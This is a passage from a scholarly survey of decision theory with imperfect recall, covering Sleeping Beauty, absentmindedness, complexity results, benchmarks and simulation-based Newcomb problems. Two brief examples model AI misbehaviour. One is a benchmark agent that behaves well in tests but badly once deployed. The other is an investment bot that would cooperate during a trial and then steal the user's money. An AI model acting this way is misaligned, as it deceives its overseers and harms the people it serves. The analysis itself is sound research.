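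Suppose instead that the agent makes its first choice in a red room and its second in a green room. It knows which choice it is making, but in the green room it has forgotten what it did in the red one. The payoffs are the same, but there are now two information sets. If the agent's policy is A in both rooms, switching to B in only one of them earns 0 under either theory, because the EDT agent also takes its policy in the other room as given. Neither agent therefore has a reason to switch in either room, and both earn 1.

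| Policy | Ex ante payoff | One set: CDT with GT | One set: EDT with GDH | Two sets: either pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | Stays | Moves to B | Stays |
| B with probability 1/3 | 2/3 | Stays | Moves to B | Stays |
| Always B | 2 | Stays | Stays | Stays |

No course of events passes through the same set twice, so there is no absentmindedness and the two tests are identical. The last column therefore covers both pairings.

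Tewolde and colleagues show that the equilibria of EDT with GDH are exactly the Nash equilibria of a game with one player for each information set, in which all players get the same payoff. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore call such policies *multiselves equilibria* in *Imperfect-Recall Games*. The selves in the red and green rooms would have to change together to reach the better equilibrium.

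### How far the evidence should reach

An evidential decision theorist might object to holding the choice in the other room fixed. If the two rooms differ only in colour, choosing B in the red room is good evidence that the agent also chooses B in the green one. An agent reasoning this way would move to B in both rooms and get 2.

But the same reasoning can lose money in other cases. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2017) constructs bets that exploit evidential decision theorists whether they assign heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3. The argument assumes that the agent treats its act as evidence about choices it makes with different but symmetric information.

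The ticket shows how this can happen. Suppose Beauty's room is white at one waking and black at the other if the coin lands tails, in random order. If it lands heads, the room at her only waking is equally likely to be white or black. She wakes in a white room. A white waking is certain on tails and has a chance of 1/2 on heads, so under GDH her credence in heads is now

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3.

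GT gives the same answer. If she also takes buying in the white room as evidence that she buys in the black room, her gain on tails again counts four times, and she pays up to 4/5. The colours don't change what the tickets are worth, so the right limit is still 2/3, which she reaches if she holds her policy in the black room fixed.

The success of EDT with GDH depends on what the agent treats its choice as evidence about. The theorem assumes that a choice is evidence only about other points in the same information set. But choices in similar situations are often correlated too, so someone who finds EDT convincing may not be able to accept this restriction.

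### What this means for 1/3 and 1/2

Beauty's betting cannot settle the question by itself, because an agent who buys at prices up to 2/3 may hold either credence. But causal theorists have a practical reason to answer 1/3, and evidential theorists have one to answer 1/2, at least if they accept the restriction just described.

In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer examines additive games, in which the total payoff is the sum of what the agent wins at each waking. The ticket is an example, unlike the game of A and B. He finds that in additive games CDT with the answer 1/3 maximises the ex ante payoff, while CDT with the answer 1/2 may not. But he doesn't think this necessarily settles which credence is correct.

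This caution is justified because a person's betting odds can differ from her credences. Suppose a shop sells a ticket that pays 1 if a coin lands tails, and makes the customer buy a second one at the same price when it does. A sensible customer would pay up to 2/3 per ticket while remaining certain that the coin is fair, because the price reflects how many tickets she will end up with as well as how likely tails is. Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb argued in 2006 that credences and betting odds can also differ in cases like Beauty's.

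The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* rejects that explanation but also denies that a Dutch book shows that a Beauty who answers 1/2 is irrational. Causal theorists have a precedent for this view in Lewis's remark that two-boxers can choose rationally and still end up poorer. But the view is harder to defend here, because Beauty loses her own money and could have foreseen the loss on Sunday.

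Another approach is to ask which credence is most accurate. Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton suggested measuring this by the squared distance between a credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails. If Beauty's credence in heads is x, the distance squared is (1 − x)² on heads and x² on tails. Adding up the errors at all her wakings gives an expected total of

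0.5(1 − x)² + 0.5 × 2x²,

which is smallest at x = 1/3. Averaging over the wakings in each course of events removes the 2, and the best x becomes 1/2. The choice between counting a repeated error once or twice therefore comes back in another form. Briggs concludes that it again depends on one's decision theory.

Other arguments, such as Elga's, do not use rewards. Briggs also argues, without using rewards, that the answer 1/2 is unstable. In the example with coloured rooms, a Beauty who uses GDH moves from 1/2 to 1/3 whichever colour she sees, although she learns nothing about the coin from the colour that she could not have predicted. Any random detail that always differs between two wakings would have the same effect, even a fly on the wall. Under GT, her credence is 1/3 with or without such details. Defenders of 1/2 must either accept this sensitivity or find a different general rule.

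Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, supposes that Beauty dreams before she wakes, with a credence of 1/2 in heads. Learning that the researchers are waking her today then lowers that credence. Suppose, for example, that she dreams on both days and, while dreaming, thinks either day equally likely however the coin landed. The chance of being woken that day is then 1/2 on heads and 1 on tails, so her credence falls to 1/3 when she wakes. Ackermans uses this to argue against Lewis's position and argues that Schwarz's new defence of it, from 2025, also fails. Someone who uses GDH might resist the argument by rejecting this way of updating, as they do when Beauty learns that it is Monday.

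An agent that ranks whole policies ex ante can set its limit at 2/3 without answering Elga's question. An agent that decides only on waking needs some answer. The same need can arise without sleep or drugs, as when a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem suspects that it may be the predictor's simulation. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether suitable beliefs about where it is could lead such an agent to the ex ante optimal policy.

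## Computing the best forgetful policy and the value of memory

For the driver, finding the best policy took a line of algebra. In larger problems it may take longer than any computer can run.

### The payoff as a polynomial

A policy's ex ante payoff is the sum, over all possible endings, of the payoff at each ending times the probability of reaching it. That probability is the product of the probabilities of all the choices and chance events that lead to the ending. The sum is a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities. The driver's payoff was 4p(1 − p) + p², where the p² comes from continuing twice at the same information set.

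In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues also showed how to do the reverse and turn any polynomial in such probabilities into a forgetful decision problem. For example, in the polynomial 2x²y − 3xyz, x, y and z can be the probabilities that an agent answers "yes" to questions X, Y and Z, respectively.

1. A fair coin selects one of the polynomial's two terms.
2. If it selects the first term, the agent has to answer X twice and Y once. It gets 4 if it always says yes, and 0 otherwise.
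3. If it selects the second term, the agent has to answer X, Y and Z once each. It loses 6 if it always says yes, and gets 0 otherwise.

The agent never learns which term the coin selected and can't remember its earlier answers. Its expected payoff is ½ × 4x²y − ½ × 6xyz, which is the original polynomial. The best policy is to say yes to X and Y and no to Z, which earns 2. A fast general method for finding the best forgetful policy would therefore also maximise polynomials quickly, and no known method does that.

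### Why the best policy is hard to find

Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which one can efficiently check a proposed proof of a "yes". A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. It is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every problem in it. Most researchers believe that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution.

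Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that a lone agent with perfect recall can find its best policy efficiently. They also proved an early hardness result for agents that forget. A proof by Tewolde and colleagues shows why the problem is hard for such agents. It starts with a puzzle that has many true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Deciding whether all the conditions can hold together is a standard NP-hard problem. In the proof, chance picks one condition and the agent gives values for its three variables, one at a time, earning 1 if its answers satisfy the condition.

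When asked about A, the agent doesn't know which condition chance picked or what it has already answered, so it has to use the same rule for A in every condition. It can be sure of earning 1 only if a single set of values satisfies the whole list. Anyone who could find its best policy could therefore solve the puzzle.

This example has no absentmindedness. With absentmindedness, the problem is NP-hard even if there is only one information set and the tree is three moves deep, including a chance move. The difficulty then comes from the number of actions. The driver's problem is easy because he has only two actions, so he has only one probability to choose.

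Finding an approximate answer is also hard. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and we know that either some policy reaches a given target or every policy misses it by at least some fixed margin. Telling these cases apart is NP-hard for any margin below 1/8. Deciding exactly whether some policy reaches the target may be even harder, partly because the best probabilities can be irrational numbers.

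### Forgetful problems that are easy

An agent with *A-loss recall* can still find its best policy efficiently. Such an agent may forget which action it took at an earlier information set, but it forgets nothing else.

Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) extend this to some problems where the agent seems to forget more. In their example, Alice and Bob form a team, which we can treat as one forgetful agent. Someone rolls a three-sided die numbered 0, 1 and 2. Alice chooses heads or tails, and then Bob does. They win by matching if the number is even and by differing if it is odd.

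If neither Alice nor Bob sees anything, the team has A-loss recall, because it forgets only Alice's choice. Suppose instead that Alice can tell a 2 from the other numbers, while Bob still sees nothing. By the time Bob chooses, the team has also forgotten whether the die showed a 2. But Bob's choice doesn't depend on anything that happens before it, so we can redraw the tree with Bob choosing first. Each ending keeps its probability and payoff, and the team now forgets only Bob's choice, so the redrawn problem has A-loss recall. An efficient test can detect when such a reordering exists.

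If Bob sees Alice's coin but not the die, reordering is not enough. Gimbert and colleagues prove that any problem without absentmindedness can still be converted into one with A-loss recall, but the converted problem may be exponentially larger. Their method does not cover the absentminded driver.

### Settling for an equilibrium

An agent that can't find the best policy might look for an equilibrium instead. Tewolde and colleagues proved that the equilibria of CDT with GT are exactly the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) points* of the payoff polynomial. At a KKT point, the payoff doesn't slope upward in any direction the agent could shift its probabilities. The agent can therefore use gradient ascent to search for an equilibrium.

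A KKT point can be much worse than the best policy. On the road with three exits, always exiting is a KKT point that earns 0, while the best policy earns about 1.83. Always exiting is a KKT point because a driver who continues with a small probability c earns about 10c², which has zero slope at c = 0. In CDT's terms, continuing once gains him nothing if he expects to leave at the next exit.

Finding a KKT point to very high precision is complete for *CLS* (continuous local search), which is roughly the class of problems where a solution must exist because a smooth, bounded function can't keep improving forever. Researchers know no efficient method for the hardest problems in CLS, but these are probably not NP-hard. The 2023 proof that the problem belongs to CLS required a known lower limit on how often the agent visits any information set that it visits at all. In 2024, Tewolde and colleagues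 avoided this condition by measuring every gain ex ante. Gradient methods are efficient when the required precision is lower.

Equilibria of EDT with GDH are harder to find. When there is only one information set, such an equilibrium is an optimal policy, so finding one is as hard as finding an optimal policy. Deciding whether any such equilibrium reaches a target payoff is NP-hard. No algorithm can efficiently approximate an equilibrium to any desired accuracy, unless randomised algorithms that never err can solve every problem in NP quickly on average.

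If the number of actions at each information set is limited, the problem is complete for *PLS* (polynomial local search), a class of problems in which a solution must exist because a series of improvements has to end. The agent can find an equilibrium by improving its rule at one information set at a time until no change helps.

Tewolde and colleagues ask whether these results favour CDT for agents with limited computing power. CDT's advantage is partly due to a weaker test, since every equilibrium of EDT with GDH is also an equilibrium of CDT with GT. On the three-exit road, a policy that earns nothing passes this weaker test.

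### When several players forget

A game with more than one player may have no equilibrium if a player forgets her past choices. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, a footballer taking a penalty chooses left or right before the whistle, forgets her choice, and chooses again just before she kicks. She can succeed only if the two choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way.

If either player favours one side, the other can exploit this, so in a Nash equilibrium both would have to be unpredictable. But if the footballer randomises evenly at both points, her choices clash half the time. She would do better to pick one side and choose it both times, but then the goalkeeper would dive that way.

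Deciding whether a Nash equilibrium exists, even approximately, is complete for *Σ₂ᴾ*, and so is the same problem for equilibria of EDT with GDH. This class lies above NP and includes questions of the form "is there a choice that no reply can defeat?" Equilibria of CDT with GT always exist, and finding one is complete for *PPAD*, a class that also includes finding Nash equilibria in ordinary games. The table gives the results for approximate solutions at very high precision.

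| Solution | One forgetful agent | Several players |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy, or Nash equilibrium | NP-complete to decide whether a policy reaches a target | Σ₂ᴾ-complete to decide whether one exists |
| EDT with GDH | PLS-complete to find, with a limited number of actions | Σ₂ᴾ-complete to decide whether one exists |
| CDT with GT | CLS-complete to find | PPAD-complete to find |

These problems remain hard even without chance events, because a forgetful agent can supply the randomness itself. A forgetful agent that must choose left once and right once, in either order, does best by choosing each direction with probability 1/2 both times.

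### How well algorithms do in practice

Hardness results describe the worst case, and typical problems may be easier. In February 2026, Tewolde and colleagues published the first set of benchmarks for forgetful decision problems, with 61 problems of three kinds:

- **Testing.** Someone tests an agent in one or more scenarios before deploying it, and it can't tell a test from the real thing.
- **Detection.** An agent searches a network for groups of suitable people, such as blood donors, and has to forget everyone it finds unsuitable. It is like playing Battleships without remembering your misses.
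- **Random.** A program generates the tree, the information sets and the payoffs at random.

In a simple testing problem, the tester runs a test with probability 4/5, then decides in the same way whether to run a second. An agent that behaves badly in a test gets 0. Once deployed, it gets 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well. If it behaves well with probability g, it can expect

(10 − 9g)(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²).

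This is greatest at g ≈ 0.55, where it is about 2.43. But always behaving badly is also a KKT point, with a value of 2, and gradient ascent ends there if it starts at a g below about 0.02.

The researchers compared three approaches. Gurobi, a commercial solver, guarantees the best policy if it finishes. The other two approaches look only for KKT points. One is gradient ascent, along with two variants, optimistic gradient ascent and AMSGrad. The other is *regret matching*, a family of methods known from poker programs. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current policy. It then chooses actions in proportion to their totals, ignoring negative ones. A variant called RM⁺ resets negative totals to zero at every step, and both methods also have "predictive" versions.

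Most runs had a four-hour limit. The table shows how often each method found the highest value of any method, including ties, and how often it converged.

| Method | Highest value (% of problems) | Converged (% of problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 36.1 | 27.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 44.3 | 72.1 |
| Optimistic gradient ascent | 44.3 | 72.1 |
| AMSGrad | 60.7 | 98.4 |
| Regret matching | 70.5 | 83.6 |
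| RM⁺ | 70.5 | 90.2 |
| Predictive regret matching | 73.8 | 78.7 |
| Predictive RM⁺ | 70.5 | 80.3 |

Gurobi finished only on small problems, with up to about 100,000 nodes for testing problems and 20,000 for the other two kinds. On a testing problem with 13,000 nodes, Gurobi took over four minutes to find a policy that RM⁺ found in one second. On one with 4 million nodes, RM⁺ took 7 minutes and gradient ascent took 45 minutes. Regret matching also has no step size to tune, whereas the researchers tried several settings for each gradient method and reported the best.

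AMSGrad converged most often, but sometimes to a worse policy. On a detection problem with 2.2 million nodes, it stopped after 23 minutes at a value of 15.87, while RM⁺ took over three hours to reach 16.36. Regret matching can also miss the best policy. On a random problem with 42,000 nodes, it reached a value of 0.65, while Gurobi found a policy with a value of 0.69 before running out of time.

### The value of recall

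*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a forgetful agent would gain from perfect memory. It defines the *value of recall* as the agent's payoff with perfect recall divided by its payoff without it. Perfect recall restores only information the agent once had.

A driver who remembers whether he has passed a junction continues at the first and exits at the second, which earns 4. Without memory, his best plan earns 4/3 on average, so the value of recall, which is the ratio of the two payoffs, is 3.

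Berker and colleagues also give an upper limit on the value of recall that doesn't require finding the best plan. To get home, the driver has to continue at the first exit and leave at the second. If he continues with probability 1/2 at each exit, he gets home with probability 1/4, so he can earn at least 4 × 1/4 = 1 without memory. He can earn at most 4 with memory, so the value of recall can't exceed 4/1 = 4. The true value is lower because the forgetful driver also earns something when he ends up at the motel.

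The value of recall has no upper limit that holds for all problems. In one of the paper's examples, Lenny has to choose left n/2 times and then right n/2 times, and forgets everything after each choice. He earns 1 if he gets the whole sequence right and 0 otherwise. His best policy is to choose left or right with equal probability each time, which succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the value of recall is 2ⁿ.

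Forgetting a chance event can do just as much harm. Dory sees which of n equally likely options was picked at random and has to name it twice, but she forgets it after naming it once. She succeeds every time with memory and one time in n without it.

| Problem | With memory | Without memory | Value of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver with two junctions | 4 | 4/3 | 3 |
| Road with three exits | 10 | 1.83 | 5.5 |
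| Lenny, 10 choices | 1 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 |
| Dory, 6 options | 1 | 1/6 | 6 |

If a lone agent faces neither chance events nor absentmindedness, the value of recall is 1, because the agent can follow a fixed list of actions without remembering the ones it has already taken. In general, the value is NP-hard to compute.

The ratio makes sense only if no payoff is negative, and it depends on where the payoff scale is set to zero. Adding 1 to all the driver's payoffs lowers the ratio from 3 to about 2.1, although his problem is the same. The ratio is therefore a poor way to compare the importance of memory in problems whose payoffs have no natural zero.

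### When better memory makes things worse

An agent that settles for an equilibrium can lose by remembering more, but a lone agent that always finds its best policy can't, since it can ignore what it remembers. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice. It earns 1 for choosing left both times, 0.1 for choosing right and then left, and 0 if its second choice is right. If it forgets its first choice, the only equilibrium is to choose left both times.

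If the agent remembers, there is another equilibrium, in which it starts with right because it expects that if it started with left, it would then choose right. This expectation is foolish, but the equilibrium test doesn't check it because the agent never starts with left. Berker and colleagues propose stricter tests that also check choices at points the agent doesn't reach. With perfect recall, these tests rule out such equilibria, but an agent whose memory improves only partly can still end up in a worse equilibrium.

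Better memory can also harm everyone when there are other players. In another of their examples, Alice considers letting an investment bot manage her money after a free trial. If the bot can't tell whether the trial is over, cheating is risky, because Alice may catch it before it has any of her money. It therefore cooperates, and she trusts it. A bot with perfect recall would cooperate in the trial and steal the money afterwards. Alice foresees this and doesn't invest, so both are worse off.

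### Why an agent might have to forget

Programs can store almost everything, but their designers may have reasons, such as privacy, not to let them. Tewolde and colleagues describe a system that takes over a car when the human driver makes a serious mistake. It has to judge how good the driver is, although the law may forbid it to store information about the driver.

Sometimes a record of past choices exists, but the agent can't access it when it chooses. A company might run the same recommendation program on many phones that contact its servers only once a day. Between contacts, no copy has access to what the others have shown their users. If the company wants to learn what people like, the copies should randomise their recommendations, because a fixed rule would show everyone the same thing.

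Designers also use forgetting to make large games manageable. A poker program can't work with a complete model of the game, so it uses a coarser one that treats similar situations as the same. Forgetting unimportant details of earlier rounds leaves room for a finer model of the current round. According to Tewolde and colleagues, such models were a key part of the first programs to beat the best humans at no-limit Texas hold'em.

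### Gaining from the power to forget

The investment bot would benefit if it could convince Alice that it will forget. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) models this ability as an imaginary pill. A player can take the pill once, either to forget chosen information or to commit to forgetting something it hasn't learned yet. The player remembers taking the pill, and the other players see it being taken.

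One use of forgetting is in selling information. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but once it has seen the information, it no longer needs to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem, which can prevent a sale that would benefit both sides. If the buyer can commit to forgetting what it has seen unless it pays, the seller can safely show it everything.

Schlegel and Sun argue that the pill would also help people share information for a single use, and help bargainers who would otherwise hold out in order to build a reputation for toughness. It would also help a monopolist whose customers delay buying because they expect its price to fall. In all these cases the gain comes from how others respond, so it depends on whether they believe the player has really forgotten.

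A person can't easily prove this, and a program might keep a hidden copy. Schlegel and Sun suggest running the program in a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of a computer that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. Others could then verify that the code deletes the information. But attackers have extracted secrets from such environments by observing timing and patterns of memory use, so the guarantee depends on how well the hardware resists these attacks.

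## When reading code means running it

A predictor who runs an agent's code to forecast its choice creates a copy of the agent. If neither the agent nor its copy can tell which of them is the simulation, and the agent remembers nothing of the simulated run, it is also in much the same position as the absent-minded driver. Tewolde and colleagues treat such simulations as imperfect recall, because the real agent lacks information that it had when it was simulated.

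### Newcomb's problem with one information set

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs one simulation of the agent, and puts $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent takes only that box. The simulated agent seems to see the same two boxes as the real one. Every run of the problem then includes two decision points, the simulated choice and the real one, which belong to the same information set. Let the agent take only box B with probability p, drawing independently each time.

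| Simulated run | Real run | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | p² | 1,000,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | p(1 − p) | 1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | p(1 − p) | 0 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | (1 − p)² | 1,000 |

The average payoff simplifies to

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

The simulated choice determines the first term and the real choice determines the second. The payoff is greatest at p = 1, so the best policy is to always take one box. Unlike the driver, this agent doesn't gain by randomising, because any chance of the ideal combination in the second row comes with an equal chance of ending up with nothing.

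Now consider an agent that follows CDT with GT, which weights each decision point by the probability of reaching it. The agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real run. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill box B, which gains $1,000,000. If it is real, taking one box loses $1,000. The average gain is

½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = 499,500,

so the agent takes one box, without supposing that its choice affects the past. Neal makes the same calculation, and points out that two runs each gaining 499,500 account for the whole difference of $999,000 between always taking one box and always taking both. The agent doesn't even need to think the two possibilities equally likely. One-boxing is better whenever the probability of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

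GDH also gives each run a probability of 1/2, because every course of events passes through the information set exactly twice. The dispute over Sleeping Beauty therefore makes no difference here. EDT with GDH compares the average payoffs of different values of p and also chooses p = 1.

The loan example works similarly if the lender's program runs the borrower's program with a made-up bank balance. A borrower that repays with probability p gets the loan with probability p, so its expected payoff is p(3 − p), which is greatest at p = 1. A borrower that has this policy and uses CDT with GT thinks it may still be in the simulation when it sees the money in its account. Repaying gains it 2 if it is simulated and loses it 1 if it is real, so it repays on the due date without having committed to do so beforehand.

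### Where CDT can still go wrong

Neal also considers a predictor who runs three simulations and puts the million in box B if at least two of them take one box. If the agent takes one box with probability p, box B contains the million with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, and the best p is about 0.99983. This earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box, because the real agent occasionally collects the extra $1,000, and a single simulation that takes both boxes doesn't change the majority. A CDT agent with this policy has no reason to change it.

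But the policy of always taking both boxes passes the same test. If two of the simulations take both boxes, the third can't produce a majority for one-boxing. The agent therefore expects to gain nothing by one-boxing if it is simulated and to lose $1,000 if it is real. It keeps taking both boxes and ends up with $1,000. Under EDT with GDH, the agent assumes that a new rule would apply in all four runs, so it switches to the best policy.

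Something similar happens with blackmail. Suppose the blackmailer simulates the victim reading her letter and sends a real letter only if the simulated victim pays the $1,000. A victim who always refuses never receives a real letter. But a CDT agent whose policy is to pay thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real. Refusing would save $1,000 if it is simulated and cost an extra $999,000 if it is real, so it pays. Refusing is also an equilibrium, because an agent whose policy is to refuse knows that if it sees a letter, it is in the simulation, where refusing saves $1,000. Uncertainty about being a simulation therefore allows a CDT agent to refuse blackmail but doesn't ensure that it will.

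### Who proposed the argument

Several people thought of the simulation argument independently. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2005) published it in a blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. Neal (2006) mentioned in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that he had written a paper on the idea twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* had rejected. Lewis had already described predicting someone by making a replica of them, but Neal notes that Lewis showed no sign of realizing that the person choosing might be the replica.

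Neal thinks only a simulation could predict people almost perfectly, because a choice may depend on small accidents, such as which memories come to mind or whether a pencil breaks during a calculation.

The argument also answers one of Nozick's reasons for taking both boxes. He imagined a friend who can see into box B from behind and would advise taking both boxes whatever was in it. Neal replies that if you are the simulation, the friend may not be there. A friend who understood the situation would advise you to take one box.

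Oesterheld, Cooper and Conitzer later connected the argument to the theory of forgetful agents in their 2024 paper on CDT and the ex ante optimal policy.

### What the simulated run must see and want

The two runs belong to one information set only if the agent has the same experiences in both. If the agent could tell when it was being simulated, it could take one box in the simulation and both boxes in reality, and leave with $1,001,000. The prediction would then be wrong, so an accurate predictor has to keep the agent from telling the two runs apart.

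For people, this means a detailed simulation would have to be conscious in the same way as the original. Neal assumes it would be, but acknowledges that others disagree. If simulations had no experiences, anyone who had experiences would know they were not simulated. A program and its inputs are easy to copy, but Neal also doubts that anyone could copy a person perfectly, since quantum physics rules out duplicating a physical state without disturbing it.

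The simulated run must also care about the money the real agent receives, an assumption Aaronson stated in a comment on his *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*. The predictor will probably shut the simulation down once it has the simulation's choice, so a simulation that cares only about itself gains nothing from a full box. A selfish CDT agent therefore takes both boxes, because its choice can benefit it only if it is real.

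Neal finds such selfishness bizarre and doubts that it is coherent. He argues that a person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared nothing for a near-duplicate would have no reason to care about their own future self. But decision theorists usually take an agent's goals as given, and wanting money for oneself but not for one's duplicate is not obviously contradictory. The argument doesn't need selfishness to be incoherent, because a little sympathy is enough. If the two runs are equally likely and the simulation values each dollar the real agent gets at more than a tenth of a cent, CDT recommends one box. The problem also disappears if the agent had always meant to give the money to charity, as Neal suggested in 2006, because the simulation and the real agent then have the same goal.

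### When there is no second run

A predictor who relies on statistics never runs the agent's code, so a CDT agent who knows this has no reason to think it might be a simulation. Neal defends taking both boxes here by describing an *impersonal* version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor fills box B for everyone if most people in the population would take one box, and for no one otherwise. A participant who thinks she is typical and doesn't know which choice is more common will treat her own choice as evidence of what most people do, so EDT can recommend taking one box. But in any population, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one, so one-boxers can't defend their choice by saying that they end up richer.

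Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer in every version of the problem, but his argument is about people. A predictor can sometimes forecast a program perfectly by proving what it will do, as FairBot does. Suppose the predictor proves that a short program will take both boxes, so she leaves box B empty. She has never run the program, so no earlier run of it could have caused her to fill the box. A CDT agent that knows how she works takes both boxes and gets $1,000, however reliable her proofs are.

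Uncertainty about the predictor's method can change this. Suppose the agent initially assigns probability s to her using a simulation and 1 − s to her using a proof. The expected number of runs is then 1 + s, so under GT the agent's probability of being the simulation is s/(1 + s), and CDT recommends taking one box when s is above 0.1 per cent. Under GDH the probability is s/2, so s has to be above about 0.2 per cent. It is odd for the agent's decision to depend on s when the forecast is equally accurate with either method.

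### Choosing a policy without updating

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) proposed a rule that doesn't require a second run. Let S be the agent's program and X everything it currently remembers and perceives. For each possible output, the agent considers what would happen if S returned that output on input X. It includes the effects wherever something runs S on X and wherever a different program must logically give the same output. The agent then chooses the output with the best expected consequences.

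Such an agent never asks how likely it is to be the simulation, so it needs neither GT nor GDH. It also doesn't revise its initial probabilities of possible worlds. If nothing in a possible world depends on what S returns on X, that world adds the same amount to the value of every option, so the agent can ignore it. *Updateless decision theory*, the relative of FDT that Demski defended in the bomb case, grew out of this proposal.

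Dai illustrates the rule with *counterfactual mugging*. An agent has $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, she asks the agent for the $100. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying leaves the agent with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, or $5,050 on average. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, CDT and EDT agents would see the value of agreeing beforehand to pay, but they refuse when asked.

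If the predictor simulates the agent, a CDT agent that sees heads has a reason to pay, because it might be either the real agent after heads or the simulation the predictor runs after tails. These are equally likely, so paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950 more than refusing. If the predictor instead proves what the agent would do, a CDT agent that sees heads knows the coin landed heads, so it keeps its $100. Dai's agent pays in both cases, as long as it judges that the prediction depends on its output. Critics of FDT would object, as they do in the bomb case, that the agent is giving up money it knows it won't get back.

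Dai does not explain how an agent should work out what follows logically from its output. He assumes that it has some "mathematical intuition" for estimating this. FDT has the same gap. The proposal avoids having to decide which run the agent is, but it still needs an account of which other computations depend on the agent's choice.

The original rule also chooses an output only for the input the agent has received. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes the later version, in which the agent first finds the best complete policy, then looks up the output that policy assigns to its actual input. In the red and green rooms problem, an agent that considers one room at a time may keep choosing A, but one that ranks complete policies chooses B in both rooms and earns more.

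### Copies with separate payoffs

*Another attempt to explain UDT*, a 2010 post, describes Dai's idea as acting as if you were all your copies at once until you learn which one you are. This idea does not settle whose payoff an agent should try to increase. In Newcomb's problem, both runs of the agent's code can try to increase the same sum of money, but in the twin dilemma each copy receives its own payoff.

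Suppose two exact copies play for the standard payoffs and neither knows which copy it is. As in the simulation case, the two decision points are in one information set, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be at either. A selfish CDT agent still defects because, whichever copy it is, cooperating would lower its own payoff by 1 and give the 3 to the other copy.

As before, a CDT agent cooperates if it values the other copy's payoff at more than a third of its own. In Newcomb's problem, a thousandth is enough for the simulation to take only one box, because the prize is large compared with the cost.

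A selfish CDT agent would also cooperate if it had chosen its policy before being copied, provided that its program can't treat the original and the copy differently. If the program could, an agent that cared only about the original would have the original defect and the copy cooperate. An updateless agent doesn't need to choose its policy before the copying, because afterwards it still follows the policy that was best at the outset.

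When an agent forgets its past choices, all its runs share one payoff by construction. The driver's journey has one ending, and he wants the same ending at both junctions. The simulation case needs the further assumption that the agent in one run sympathises with the person in the other, and in the copy case a CDT agent will cooperate only if it values its copy's payoff.

### The three situations compared

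| | A predictor reads the code | An exact copy is the other player | The agent forgets its past choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where else is the code run?** | In the predictor's simulation, or nowhere if she uses a proof or statistics | In the other player | At the agent's own earlier or later decisions |
| **Whose payoff counts?** | The real agent's, which a simulated run may or may not care about | Each copy's own, unless the copies also value each other's | The one agent's, at every decision |
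| **What can each run observe?** | The same apparent situation, but not whether it is simulated | The same input, but not the other copy's choice | The same surroundings, but not whether it has already chosen |
| **Which decision rules agree?** | In Newcomb's problem with one simulation and a shared goal, CDT with GT, EDT with GDH and updateless choice all take one box. With a proof, CDT takes both. | EDT and updateless choice cooperate if the program is deterministic. CDT agrees only if the agent values the other copy's payoff enough or chose its policy before the copying. | CDT with GT, EDT with GDH and updateless choice all accept the best policy, but the first two may also accept a worse one. |
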